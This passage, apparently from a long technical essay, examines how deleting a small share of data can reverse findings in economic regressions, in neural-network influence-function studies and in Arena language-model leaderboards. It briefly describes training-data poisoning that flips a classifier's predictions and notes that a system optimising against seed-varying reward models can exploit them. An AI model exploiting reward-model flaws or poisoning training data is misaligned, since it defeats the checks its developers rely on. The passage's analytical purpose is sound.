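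This criticism does not apply to the economic reversals, because Broderick and colleagues confirmed them by refitting. Findings of robustness are less certain. For example, deleting 697 households reversed the Progresa result for the poor, but a better search might have found a smaller set whose deletion also reversed it.

### Proving that no small set exists

Proving that a search has found the smallest set of observations whose removal reverses a result requires a lower bound, a guarantee that no set below a certain size can reverse the result. Even a perfect record on test data does not provide that guarantee.

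In a regression with a single predictor x and no intercept, the slope is Σxy/Σx², so its sign is the sign of Σxy. An analyst can therefore reverse a positive slope with the fewest deletions by removing the observations with the largest products xy first. With an intercept or a second predictor, this method may no longer give the fewest deletions, because each deletion also changes the other coefficients, and with them the contribution of every remaining observation.

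NetApprox handles this with a finite grid of candidate coefficients. For each candidate, it solves a linear program to find the least data that must be removed to make the coefficient of interest zero. It allows fractional deletions, such as removing 0.4 of an observation, which makes the problem easier to solve. Relaxations of this kind can also yield certificates. Deleting a whole observation is a special case of deleting a fraction, so if a solver proves that any reversal requires deleting at least 25 observations' worth of data, removing 24 observations cannot reverse the result. The method becomes computationally difficult as the number of predictors grows, because a fine enough grid becomes enormous.

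Huang and colleagues cite lower-bound algorithms by Moitra and Rohatgi, by Freund and Hopkins, and by Rubinstein and Hopkins, but left them out of their comparison because these algorithms do not readily identify which observations to delete. Such algorithms complement methods that search for a group to delete. If a greedy search reverses a result with 30 deletions and a lower-bound algorithm rules out any group smaller than 25, the smallest number of deletions that reverses it lies between 25 and 30. If the algorithm rules out only groups smaller than 3, the analyst still doesn't know whether the result is robust. For the poor households in Progresa, the refit gives the upper end of such a range, but AMIP cannot give the lower end.

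### Small effects that are real

A certificate would establish how many deletions a result can survive, but not how many it should survive. With normal scores, any effect smaller than 0.0266 noise units can be made to fail by removing 1% of the observations, however large the sample. In a trial with two equally sized groups, that threshold is about 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome, and some effects that small are real and worth having.

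Suppose a drug reduces deaths from 2% to 1.6% in a trial of 100,000 people, half of whom receive it. The control group has 1,000 deaths and the treated group has 800, and the t-statistic is about 4.8. Deleting 204 of the control patients who died, 0.2% of the sample, makes the drug look slightly harmful. This doesn't show that the drug is ineffective, because the deleted deaths were part of the evidence that it works.

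Broderick and colleagues accept the mathematics behind this objection. Their own theory shows that even a correctly specified model with unlimited data fails the check if the effect is small enough. They answer that failing the check limits how far a result can be expected to carry over but does not make it invalid. *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning* likewise presents the check as a stress test. If the signal-to-noise ratio is too low, Broderick and colleagues suggest asking a different question or finding different data, since another estimator is unlikely to help much.

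They also argue that standard errors suit some areas of research better than others. Much of twentieth-century statistics grew out of agricultural trials, where independent sampling variation describes the differences between fields well. The farmer wants a high total yield, and would welcome it even if a single plant produced the whole harvest. In a trial of small loans, the average is only a convenient summary. Average profit might rise if one household became rich and the rest were left destitute, but one could reasonably call the programme a failure.

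This is a good defence of the test as a measure of exposure, but exposure matters only if something could plausibly remove those particular observations. In the drug trial, 204 control patients would have to go missing because they died, while the treated patients who died stayed in the data. That is very unlikely if the investigators check everyone against a death register. A household survey that loses track of its most and least successful businesses is more vulnerable. AMIP shows how small a selective loss would be enough to change the conclusion, but the analyst has to judge from other evidence whether such a loss could have happened.

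### When is influence excessive?

The drug trial fails the deletion test even though no patient in it is unusual, while in the Mexico study one household accounted for most of the variance. Konrad and Kuschnig propose a significance test to distinguish these cases. It checks whether the most influential set of observations has more influence than the most influential set in an ordinary sample would have.

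An analyst who searches through every possible group of observations will always find one with a lot of influence, so that group's influence should be compared with other maxima rather than with the average influence of a random group. Extreme value theory describes how the largest of many random quantities behaves. If the limiting distribution is Gumbel, the probability of a very large maximum falls exponentially with its size, but if it is Fréchet, the probability falls only as a power, so very large influence remains possible.

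Konrad and Kuschnig derive a Fréchet limit for a deleted set of fixed size if the predictors or the residuals have heavy tails, and a Gumbel limit if neither does. If the set grows with the sample but its share of the sample shrinks to zero, the limit is Gumbel, provided that the products of predictor and residual have finite variance. Strictly speaking, neither result covers deleting a fixed 1% of the sample, because that share does not shrink.

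To run the test, the analyst estimates how heavy the tails are and uses the estimate to choose between the two distributions. She then sets the suspect observations aside, divides the rest into M blocks, finds the largest influence in each block, and fits the chosen distribution to these maxima. The maximum of a whole sample tends to be larger than that of a block, so in the Gumbel case she raises the fitted location by the scale times the logarithm of M. The p-value is the probability that a maximum drawn from the resulting distribution is at least as large as the observed one.

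Testing whether a set of observations has excessive influence can give very different results from checking whether deleting the set changes the conclusion. In a dataset on law students, deleting 77 of 20,800 observations changes the coefficient for one racial category from −0.04 to +0.11, a significant reversal, but their influence is within the expected range. Deleting another set of 17 observations only halves the coefficient, but their influence is excessive (p = 0.019). In the Boston housing data, deleting six of 506 observations makes the link between crime and house prices insignificant. Because crime rates have a heavy tail, the benchmark for influence is a Fréchet distribution, under which doubling an already large influence makes it only about eleven times rarer. Even by that lenient standard, the influence of the six observations is excessive (p = 0.001).

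An excessive set needs an explanation. In the full sparrow data, one bird out of 1,295 hides a clear relationship between head length and leg length. Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that someone entered its two measurements in the wrong columns, because swapping them would make the bird ordinary. They recommend documenting an excessive set and analysing it separately, and excluding it only if it reflects an error or is irrelevant to the question. They advise against trimming its values to match the rest of the data.

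Their main application is to Nunn and Puga's 2012 study, which reported that rugged terrain goes with lower incomes in most of the world but benefits African economies. Kuschnig and his co-authors later found that the African result loses statistical significance when the Seychelles and any one of Rwanda, Lesotho, Eswatini and the Comoros are removed. They had no way to tell whether that was more influence than two countries should have.

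According to the new test, the Seychelles have excessive influence on their own. Deleting them changes the coefficient by 0.077, while the fitted Gumbel distribution has a location of 0.020 and a scale of 0.004. The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, whereas the rounded location and scale imply one closer to one in a million, but the influence is excessive either way. Three of the four pairs also have excessive influence, with p-values of 0.004 or less. The exception is the Seychelles with Lesotho (p = 0.216). Deleting that pair changes the coefficient by 0.046, compared with a location of 0.036 and a scale of 0.007.

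Konrad and Kuschnig say that this decisively resolves the controversy, and that it supports an earlier suspicion that country size confounds the result. The first claim is too strong. The test is good evidence that the Seychelles do not follow the same pattern as the other countries, but it doesn't explain why, and a small, mountainous and prosperous island state could differ from them in many ways. The test also assumes that predictors and residuals are independent, which would be false if a country's size affected both its ruggedness and its income. The world's countries are not a random sample from some larger set, so "ordinary sampling variation" is itself a modelling assumption. The test does justify reporting the African result both with and without the Seychelles.

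## Retraining neural networks on slightly different data

Deleting the Seychelles and rerunning that regression gives the same coefficient every time. Retraining a neural network is less predictable because its loss is not convex, many different sets of weights fit the data almost equally well, and engineers usually stop training before it reaches any minimum. Two runs on identical data end with different weights if they start from different random values or process the examples in a different order, both of which are set by a number called the random seed.

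The fitted network is one draw from a distribution that depends on the data and the stopping time, and the random seed determines the draw. Deleting an observation changes this distribution, but comparing one run before the deletion with one run after it does not separate that change from the difference between two draws.

### Where training starts and stops

The lender's loan and letter show how this happens. All pairs of coefficients that sum to 4 fit equally well. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the coefficients slightly to reduce the loss, changes both by the same amount because only their sum affects the loss. It ends at 2 and 2 if it starts from 0 and 0, but at 7 and −3 if it starts from 10 and 0.

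Suppose deleting some households lowers the best sum from 4 to 3.9. One run now ends at 1.95 and 1.95, and the other at 6.95 and −3.05. The deletion moves the loan's coefficient by 0.05, while changing the starting point moves it by 5.

Stopping the first run early can also make the deletion appear to have the opposite effect. If that run stopped when the sum had reached only 3.6, then deleting the households and training to the end raises the sum by 0.3, to 3.9, even though the deletion alone lowers the best sum by 0.1, from 4.0 to 3.9.

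The inverse-Hessian formula assumes that the loss has a single minimiser and that training fully reaches it. Large networks violate these assumptions, as they did for Takeuchi's criterion. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that their training typically ends at weights that are not stationary, so the Hessian can have negative curvatures as well as flat directions. Researchers deal with this by damping, which adds a small constant to every curvature. They usually apply it to the Gauss–Newton matrix, a substitute for the Hessian that has no negative curvatures for the usual losses. Damping has the same effect as a ridge penalty on moving away from the current weights.

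### The standard experiment

A training data attribution method gives each training example a score for its effect on some output of the network, such as how strongly the network favours the right label for a particular photograph. To test the scores, researchers draw a few hundred random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train several networks on each subset with different seeds. The attribution method predicts the output for each subset without retraining, typically by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, with the actual outputs averaged over seeds and the correlation averaged over many test cases. A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets correctly for every test case.

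Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how seed noise affects this score. Let σ_F² be the variance of the expected output across subsets, which is the effect of the data, and σ_ε² the variance across seeds within a subset. With R seeds per subset,

variance of the averaged outputs = σ_F² + σ_ε²/R

The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged and only inflates the variance. With q = σ_ε²/σ_F²,

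measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + q/R)

Vary and colleagues estimated q for three networks. The first is a small image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The others are the language models BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). The last three columns, calculated from the formula, give the correlation that a perfect attribution method would appear to reach.

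| | q | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

For a typical photograph in CIFAR-10, changing the seed alters the network's output more than changing which half of the data it trains on. The ratios are probably lower for the language models because every run began from the same pretrained weights.

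Two seeds per subset are enough to correct for the noise. The spread between runs on the same subset estimates σ_ε², and subtracting σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averages leaves σ_F². If the averages of two runs have a variance of 10 and σ_ε² is 8, the noise accounts for 8/2 = 4 and the data for the remaining 6. A measured correlation of 0.50 then becomes 0.50 × √(10/6), or 0.65. With this method, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also corrected a bias in rank correlations computed from few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave the accuracy that had previously required 96.

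### Early agreement, then "fragile"

The first tests on networks removed single examples and did not separate the effect of removal from noise. Koh and Liang introduced influence functions to deep learning in 2017 with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They began with logistic regression, a convex problem, on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and found that the influence-function predictions closely matched the changes in test loss after retraining. They then trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the digits. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping. They removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and trained for another 30,000 steps. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

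This was an easy test in some respects. The network was tiny, and the 100 examples were those with the largest predicted effects. Training also resumed from the fitted weights, so it was unlikely to end at a distant minimum.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) kept the resumed training but varied the network. On a small flower dataset, where they could invert the Hessian exactly, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a ridge penalty on the weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For larger image networks, they removed the 40 most influential training examples one at a time and measured the effect on a single test image. The table gives the rank correlations with weight decay, roughly in order of network depth.

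| Network | MNIST, image with highest loss | MNIST, image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest | CIFAR-10, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

A rank correlation from 40 pairs has a standard error of about 0.16 when there is no true relationship, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. The decline from the top row to the bottom is clear, however. Weight decay did not reliably improve the correlation. On CIFAR-10, removing it cut LeNet's correlation for the highest-loss image from 0.69 to 0.09 but raised ResNet-18's from 0.42 to 0.69.

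The most informative result came from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. Basu and colleagues removed 50 influential photographs one at a time, resumed training for two more passes over the data, and found correlations below 0.15. They then gave the original network the same two extra passes with nothing removed. The loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one photograph in 1.2 million would need an unusually large effect to be detectable among changes of that size. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about the formula, because the changes in loss it was supposed to match came mostly from the extra training. Basu and colleagues suspected this and suggested removing groups of examples instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also re-examined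 the metrics and procedures behind the fragility finding, because they thought it still lacked an explanation.

### The question the formula answers

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between the formula and retraining into five parts. Two are approximation errors, one from treating a curved response as a straight line and the other from inverting the Hessian only roughly. The remaining three are differences in what the formula and the retraining set out to measure:

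- Retraining starts from the initial random weights, while the formula considers only the neighbourhood of the fitted ones.
- Damping penalises movement away from the fitted weights, and ordinary training has no such penalty.
- An unconverged network keeps changing as training continues, whether or not anyone deletes an example.

Twenty random examples were deleted, one at a time, from the training data of networks that ranged from small regressions to a two-layer language model. The three differences accounted for most of the mismatch throughout. In the language model, longer training contributed the most. For logistic regression, all five parts of the mismatch were small.

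Bae and colleagues then wrote down an objective that the formula does approximate well:

mismatch with the network's current predictions − (1/N) × loss on the deleted example + (λ/2) × (distance from the current weights)²

N is the number of training examples and λ is the damping. For squared error and cross-entropy, the first term amounts to replacing every training label with the network's own prediction, which makes the current weights optimal even if training stopped early. Bae and colleagues call the minimiser of this objective, as a function of the deleted example's weight, the proximal Bregman response function.

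For AlexNet, an image network, the formula's predictions on MNIST had a rank correlation of −0.08 with retraining from scratch, 0.58 with resumed training and 0.99 with the new objective. For ResNet-20, the figures were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. Because there were only 20 deletions, the first two figures for each network are imprecise, but a correlation of 0.99 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile and that they accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. This defence is fair if the aim is to find mislabelled examples, which they show the new objective can do. It is less useful for judging whether a conclusion would hold after retraining on slightly different data, because the new objective keeps the network close to its current weights and predictions. That excludes jumps to other minimisers with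 nearly equal loss, which could reverse the conclusion.

Later researchers adopted the revised target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models, where the Hessian can be singular. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats separating the target from its approximation as a major lesson of this work. It also adds a case that neither kind of retraining captures, in which a system's behaviour affects which data it collects next, so removing one early observation changes the later ones too.

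### Treating the fitted network as a draw

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict the distribution of trained networks. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without it in the training set. This difference is usually measured by the change in mean, but the change in variance can matter as much. In a small regression, removing one example moved the average prediction most, but removing a different one changed the distribution most. The second removal shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should make the network's output more consistent across seeds, and retraining confirmed the effect.

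They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". The CIFAR-10 ratio gives an idea of how noisy. Suppose each of the 50,000 training examples adds its own fixed amount to an output. The variance across random halves is then 50,000/4 times the variance of these amounts, so a typical example contributes 2σ_F/√50,000, or about 0.009σ_F. With q = 3.43, the standard deviation across seeds is 1.85σ_F, about 200 times that contribution. Detecting a typical example's effect at two standard errors would take roughly 340,000 runs with the example and as many without it.

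Deleting any single example could have no measurable effect on a network, even if deleting the 500 most favourable examples, 1% of the data, would have a large one. If the contributions follow a normal distribution, those 500 together add about 12σ_F, which is more than six times the spread across seeds. These figures are rough because contributions in a real network don't simply add up.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also explain why a formula derived for convex problems works in deep learning. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and calculates how a small change in one example's weight would alter each update. Under certain conditions, as training continues, the resulting derivative approaches the influence-function formula plus a component along directions with no curvature. In a regression on concrete strength, predictions from the two methods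 reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the flat directions contributed almost nothing to the predicted changes. An analyst can therefore approximate the networks that would result from deleting training data by shifting each existing network by its own influence estimate.

One condition is that the example's loss does not push the weights along a flat direction. A second derivation, for weights drawn with higher probability where the loss is lower, assumes that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum. These conditions exclude a deletion that breaks a tie between distant minimisers, as happened when the lender's misdirected household determined which point in a long flat valley was chosen. The theory supports influence functions for shifts within a valley but does not cover changes in which valley the network reaches.

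*MAGIC* (2025) takes the opposite approach and fixes the training randomness, so that the output depends only on the weights given to the data. It can then attribute one particular network's behaviour to its data, but the result applies only to that draw of the randomness. Averaging over seeds recovers the usual target.

### Better estimates of curvature

Some of the remaining error comes from the inverse Hessian. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, compare two common ways of approximating it. EKFAC treats each layer separately under simplifying assumptions, which makes it cheap enough for models with billions of parameters, but extra computing does not make it more accurate. The alternative is an iteration that does converge to the right answer, based on the series

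1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

which has a matrix version. Its weakness is in shallow directions. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and a step size of 0.09, the error shrinks by a factor of 0.1 per step in the steep direction and 0.991 in the shallow one. Getting within 1% takes two steps in the first case and about 500 in the second.

Stopping early acts as extra damping on the shallow directions, which Wang and colleagues found are important for good influence estimates. Their algorithm, ASTRA, uses EKFAC to rescale the problem before iterating, so it needs only hundreds of steps where the plain method may take thousands. It reached linear datamodeling scores of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several networks. On a convolutional network, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EKFAC without averaging, so some of that gain comes from averaging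 rather than better curvature. However, in a controlled classification test, Hong (2025) also found in *Better Hessians Matter* that more accurate Hessians consistently gave better influence scores. This improvement was not guaranteed, because the formula's assumptions fail even with an exact Hessian.

Another approach avoids inverting the Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) samples many sets of weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and measures how an example's loss and the output of interest vary together across the samples. The samples spread widely in directions with little curvature, so the covariance is large there, as the inverse Hessian would be. The method approaches the classical formula as the sample grows if the model has a proper minimiser, and it still gives a result if the model doesn't. Its estimator scales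 to billions of parameters.

### How accurate the estimates are now

Vary and colleagues give the clearest recent figure for a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on random halves of 4,656 chunks of text. EKFAC influence functions averaged over ten models scored 0.464 with five seeds per subset. According to the noise formula, perfect averaging over seeds would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall in this test comes from the attribution method.

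Scores of 0.5 to 0.6 are far higher than the near-zero correlations in early leave-one-out tests, but much of the increase comes from deleting half the data and averaging over seeds. A correlation of 0.5 means the predictions account for about a quarter of the variance between subsets. Such predictions can help find examples worth inspecting, but they are too weak to replace retraining.

Rank correlations also ignore the size of the effect. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) reports that influence functions often capture the pattern of changes but significantly underestimate their size, especially when there are many parameters. AMIP relies on the same formula and also underestimates the size of changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still concludes that influence functions in their original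 form perform poorly in practice. This is compatible with the newer scores, because those come from damped and averaged versions.

### Equal test loss, different predictions

Engineers usually judge a network by its average performance on held-out data, which can hide large differences between runs. Two networks with similar error rates can disagree on many cases, as classifiers A and B do. If each is wrong on 10% of cases, they can disagree on up to 20%. In the ImageNet control run, the two extra passes raised the network's top-five accuracy (how often the true label was among its top five guesses) only from 92.302% to 92.336%. Yet if the loss was the usual cross-entropy, a fall of 0.679 on one image means the probability of its correct label nearly doubled.

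D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. For tasks including image recognition, medical imaging and language processing, they trained sets of models that differed in little more than the random seed. The models scored almost the same on ordinary test data but diverged on stress tests, such as corrupted photographs. The bound on disagreement explains part of this, because equal error rates limit how far two models can differ on data like the test set but not on other data.

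In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) studied how likely a model's prediction for one person is to change when one other person is added to or removed from the training data. They found such changes in deep networks on real data, even where the gap between training and test error was small. How much of a change to attribute to the missing person is debatable. With the seed fixed, removing that person did cause the change, but a new seed might have caused the same change with everyone included. The decision is arbitrary to an applicant in either case, but only a comparison with reseeded models can show whether the data or the seed contributes more. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of 3.43 indicates that the seed can affect predictions more than the choice of which half of the data to use.

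Small changes in the data can have large effects even when the loss doesn't have many minimisers. Koh and Liang took an image network trained to tell dogs from fish and refitted only its last layer, which is a convex problem. It classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For each of these, they looked for a change to one of the 1,800 training photographs, too slight for a person to see, that would reverse the prediction after refitting. They succeeded for 335 of the 591, or 57%. Changing two training photographs for each test photograph reversed 77% of the predictions, and changing ten reversed all but one. These were deliberate attacks on one test image at a time. Like the deletion of a most influential set, they show what is possible, but they are little evidence of how ordinary variation in the data affects predictions.

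Averaging over several networks trained with different random seeds reduces the variation that comes from the seed, but the average still depends on the data that all the networks share. Reward models trained from human preferences also vary with the seed, and a system that optimises against them can exploit the differences.

### What retraining can establish

Retraining with enough seeds directly measures the effect of a given change in the data, without assuming convexity, convergence or a particular Hessian. To test a specific conclusion, a researcher could follow the same procedure as the economic re-analyses, but train several networks without the 1% of examples scored as most damaging. These would be compared with networks trained on all the data and networks trained without a random 1%. If only the targeted deletion reversed the conclusion, and by more than the spread across seeds,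 the conclusion would depend on those examples. If the targeted deletion did not reverse it, that would be much weaker evidence that the conclusion is robust, because scores with a correlation of 0.5 could easily miss a more damaging group.

The linear datamodeling score uses random halves of the data, so it does not directly test whether a method can find the few examples that matter most. A method could order random halves reasonably well and still do this poorly.

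The main obstacle to retraining is the compute it requires. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 small image classifiers and fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 small 8,000 times each. Their corrections reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of a few, but they note that the compute required confines these tests to small scales. The fine-tuning runs all start from one pretrained checkpoint, so they leave out pretraining, which supplies most of a language model's data. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, researchers have applied influence functions to a language model with 52 billion parameters. At that size, developers can compare the estimates with the proximal objective or test the method on smaller models, but neither check measures how far the large model's answers would change if they repeated its pretraining with a new seed or with 1% of the text removed.

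## Rankings of language models from human votes

An analyst can quickly recompute a public ranking of language models, whereas repeating a model's pretraining is too expensive for this kind of test. The best-known ranking site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site ranks the language models by fitting a small convex statistical model to the votes, so an analyst can delete some votes, refit exactly and see whether the order changes.

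### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i a score θᵢ. The probability that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Two sides with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The loss for one vote is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the actual outcome. If a favourite has an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22 when it wins and 1.61 when it loses. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable, which is the same as minimising the average loss.

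Adding the same number to every score does not change any of the probabilities, so the site has to fix one language model's score. It also needs a rule for ties, because the original statistical model allows only wins and losses. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Chatbot Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. It then converts the scores to the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and ranks the language models by score. On this scale, a model with a 7-point lead should win 51% of the time.

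The scores change smoothly with the votes, but the ranking changes abruptly when two scores cross. Suppose voters compare two models 10,000 times and the first wins 5,001 times. It leads by 0.07 points, and deleting three of its wins puts the other model ahead. Giving both models the same score would raise the average loss, which is about 0.693, by only 0.00000002.

### Finding the votes that matter

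Huang and colleagues tested whether deleting a few votes changes the top k models on several public rankings. The top k can change only if a model in it falls below a model outside it, so they tested such pairs one at a time, starting with those whose scores were closest. With 100 models and k = 5, there are 475 pairs.

For each pair of models, they use AMIP to select the votes, between any two models, whose removal should reduce the lead most. They delete those votes, refit the whole ranking, and stop if the pair has swapped places. On about 50,000 votes, checking both first place and the top five took less than three minutes on a personal computer. As in the economic re-analyses, refitting can confirm a reversal, but failing to find one does not prove that the ranking is robust.

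A vote's influence on a model's score is proportional to how surprising the vote was, measured as the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted probability of a win. If a model has an 85% chance of winning, deleting one of its losses moves its score nearly six times as far as deleting one of its wins.

The audit also covers rankings based on confidence intervals. LMArena used to compute the intervals with the bootstrap, which redraws the votes at random many times and refits the scores each time. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Huang and colleagues count first place as changed if any model joins or leaves the group sharing it.

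| Votes or games | Total | Deletions to change first place | The same, ranking by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | – |
| Chatbot Arena, model judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
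| MT-bench, model judges | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) | 40 (1.67%) |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 (2.16%) | – |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

Vision Arena tests models on questions about images, Webdev Arena tests them on web programming, and Search Arena tests models that can search the web. MT-bench is a set of 80 questions designed to distinguish models by skills such as mathematics and reasoning, and its human judges were mostly graduate students.

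Lower places on Chatbot Arena were just as fragile. Deleting three human votes changed the top five, and deleting one changed the top ten. Using language models as judges instead of humans made no consistent difference. The human ranking was usually slightly easier to change on Chatbot Arena, while the model judges' ranking was easier to change on MT-bench.

Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and careful questions make MT-bench more robust. That may be part of the reason, but the three datasets whose rankings withstand the deletion of 1% of their data are also the three smallest. As in the economic studies, reversing a lead of a given statistical strength requires removing a larger share of a small sample than of a large one. The tennis ranking changes only after 2.16% of the matches are removed, but that is just six matches. MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes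 a near-tie for first place less likely than it would be among many models.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Removing two votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to package Python classes, and the other for ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. The paper is inconsistent about which of the top two models ranked first before the removal. Since deleting a model's losses can only raise its score, GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved from second place to first, overtaking GPT-4-1106-preview.

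Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer in each case. In the MIT News article *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, Tamara Broderick, the senior author, says that the voters may have clicked on the wrong answer or not paid attention. That is possible, but the search would pick out surprising votes even if nobody had made a mistake, because they have the most influence. Even a model that wins 85% of its contests loses 15%, and deleting only those losses would overstate its strength. The Bradley-Terry model also ignores the text of the answers, so deleting a different loss to the same opponent would have had the same effect.

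Unlike human votes, NBA results aren't subject to mis-clicks, yet 17 of 109,892 results are enough to change which team ranks first. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the small gaps between the best teams. Close competition can therefore make a ranking fragile even when every record is correct.

### Unreliable ranking or tied models?

Broderick concludes from the audit that if first place depends on two or three votes among tens of thousands, a buyer cannot assume that the top model will consistently outperform the others in use. A defender of the scores could reply that the top models are tied, and that the only mistake is listing them in order.

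Huang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to decide between these readings. In each of 100 runs, they deleted a random 1% of the votes. On Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, the same model stayed first in 77% of the runs. Deleting a random 1% typically shifts the difference between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error. For the leader to lose first place in 23% of runs, it must have been ahead by only about 0.07 standard errors, whereas a conventional significance test requires 1.96. A fresh set of votes would have put the other model first almost half the time.

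It is therefore reasonable to treat the top models on Chatbot Arena as tied. Their scores were also much more stable than their ranks. If a model has 5,000 votes and its contests are moderately even, deleting two surprising losses raises its score by roughly 0.3 points. A model with a lead of that size would win 50.04% of contests against the other, so a user who picked the weaker model would lose almost nothing. The difference matters more to a developer who wants to advertise first place.

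On the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first through all 100 random deletions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lead of a few tenths of a standard error would usually be enough to produce the same result. Displacing the leader takes more deletions when it is clearly ahead. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, it took 38 further deletions to displace the leader. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, or about 0.1% of the original votes.

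They also argue that ranking by intervals does not solve the problem, since small deletions still change who is first. But the interval rule has its own sharp cutoff, because a tiny shift can separate two intervals that barely overlap and remove a model from the tied group. This may explain why Search Arena's top rank changes after fewer deletions under the interval rule than under the ordinary one. Webdev Arena is a more serious case, because the interval rule gave it a single leader. Deleting 1.52% of the votes ended that model's sole lead, much as small deletions reversed significant results in the Oregon survey.

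Ordinary noise in the votes can also change rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Deliberate vote manipulation can change rankings as well, but none of these tests depends on it.

### How Arena reports uncertainty now

The audited Chatbot Arena votes cover models from the GPT-4 era, so the count of two votes does not apply directly to the current leader. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its main text board. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. Distinguishing a seven-point lead from a tie at the usual 5% level would take roughly 9,500 votes, even if voters compared the two models directly and nothing else was uncertain.

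The total of nine million votes doesn't show how precise the top scores are, because new models start with few votes. On an undated copy of the board, Arena gives the leader 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,273 votes. The runner-up has 1,522, plus or minus 5, from 20,779 votes. In a smaller category, the leader has only 605 votes, and its score is given to plus or minus 25 points.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 the site replaced the bootstrap with a formula from large-sample theory, which gives nearly the same intervals with a fraction of the computation. At the same time, the site began weighting pairs of models that meet less often more heavily, which widened the intervals and produced more ties.

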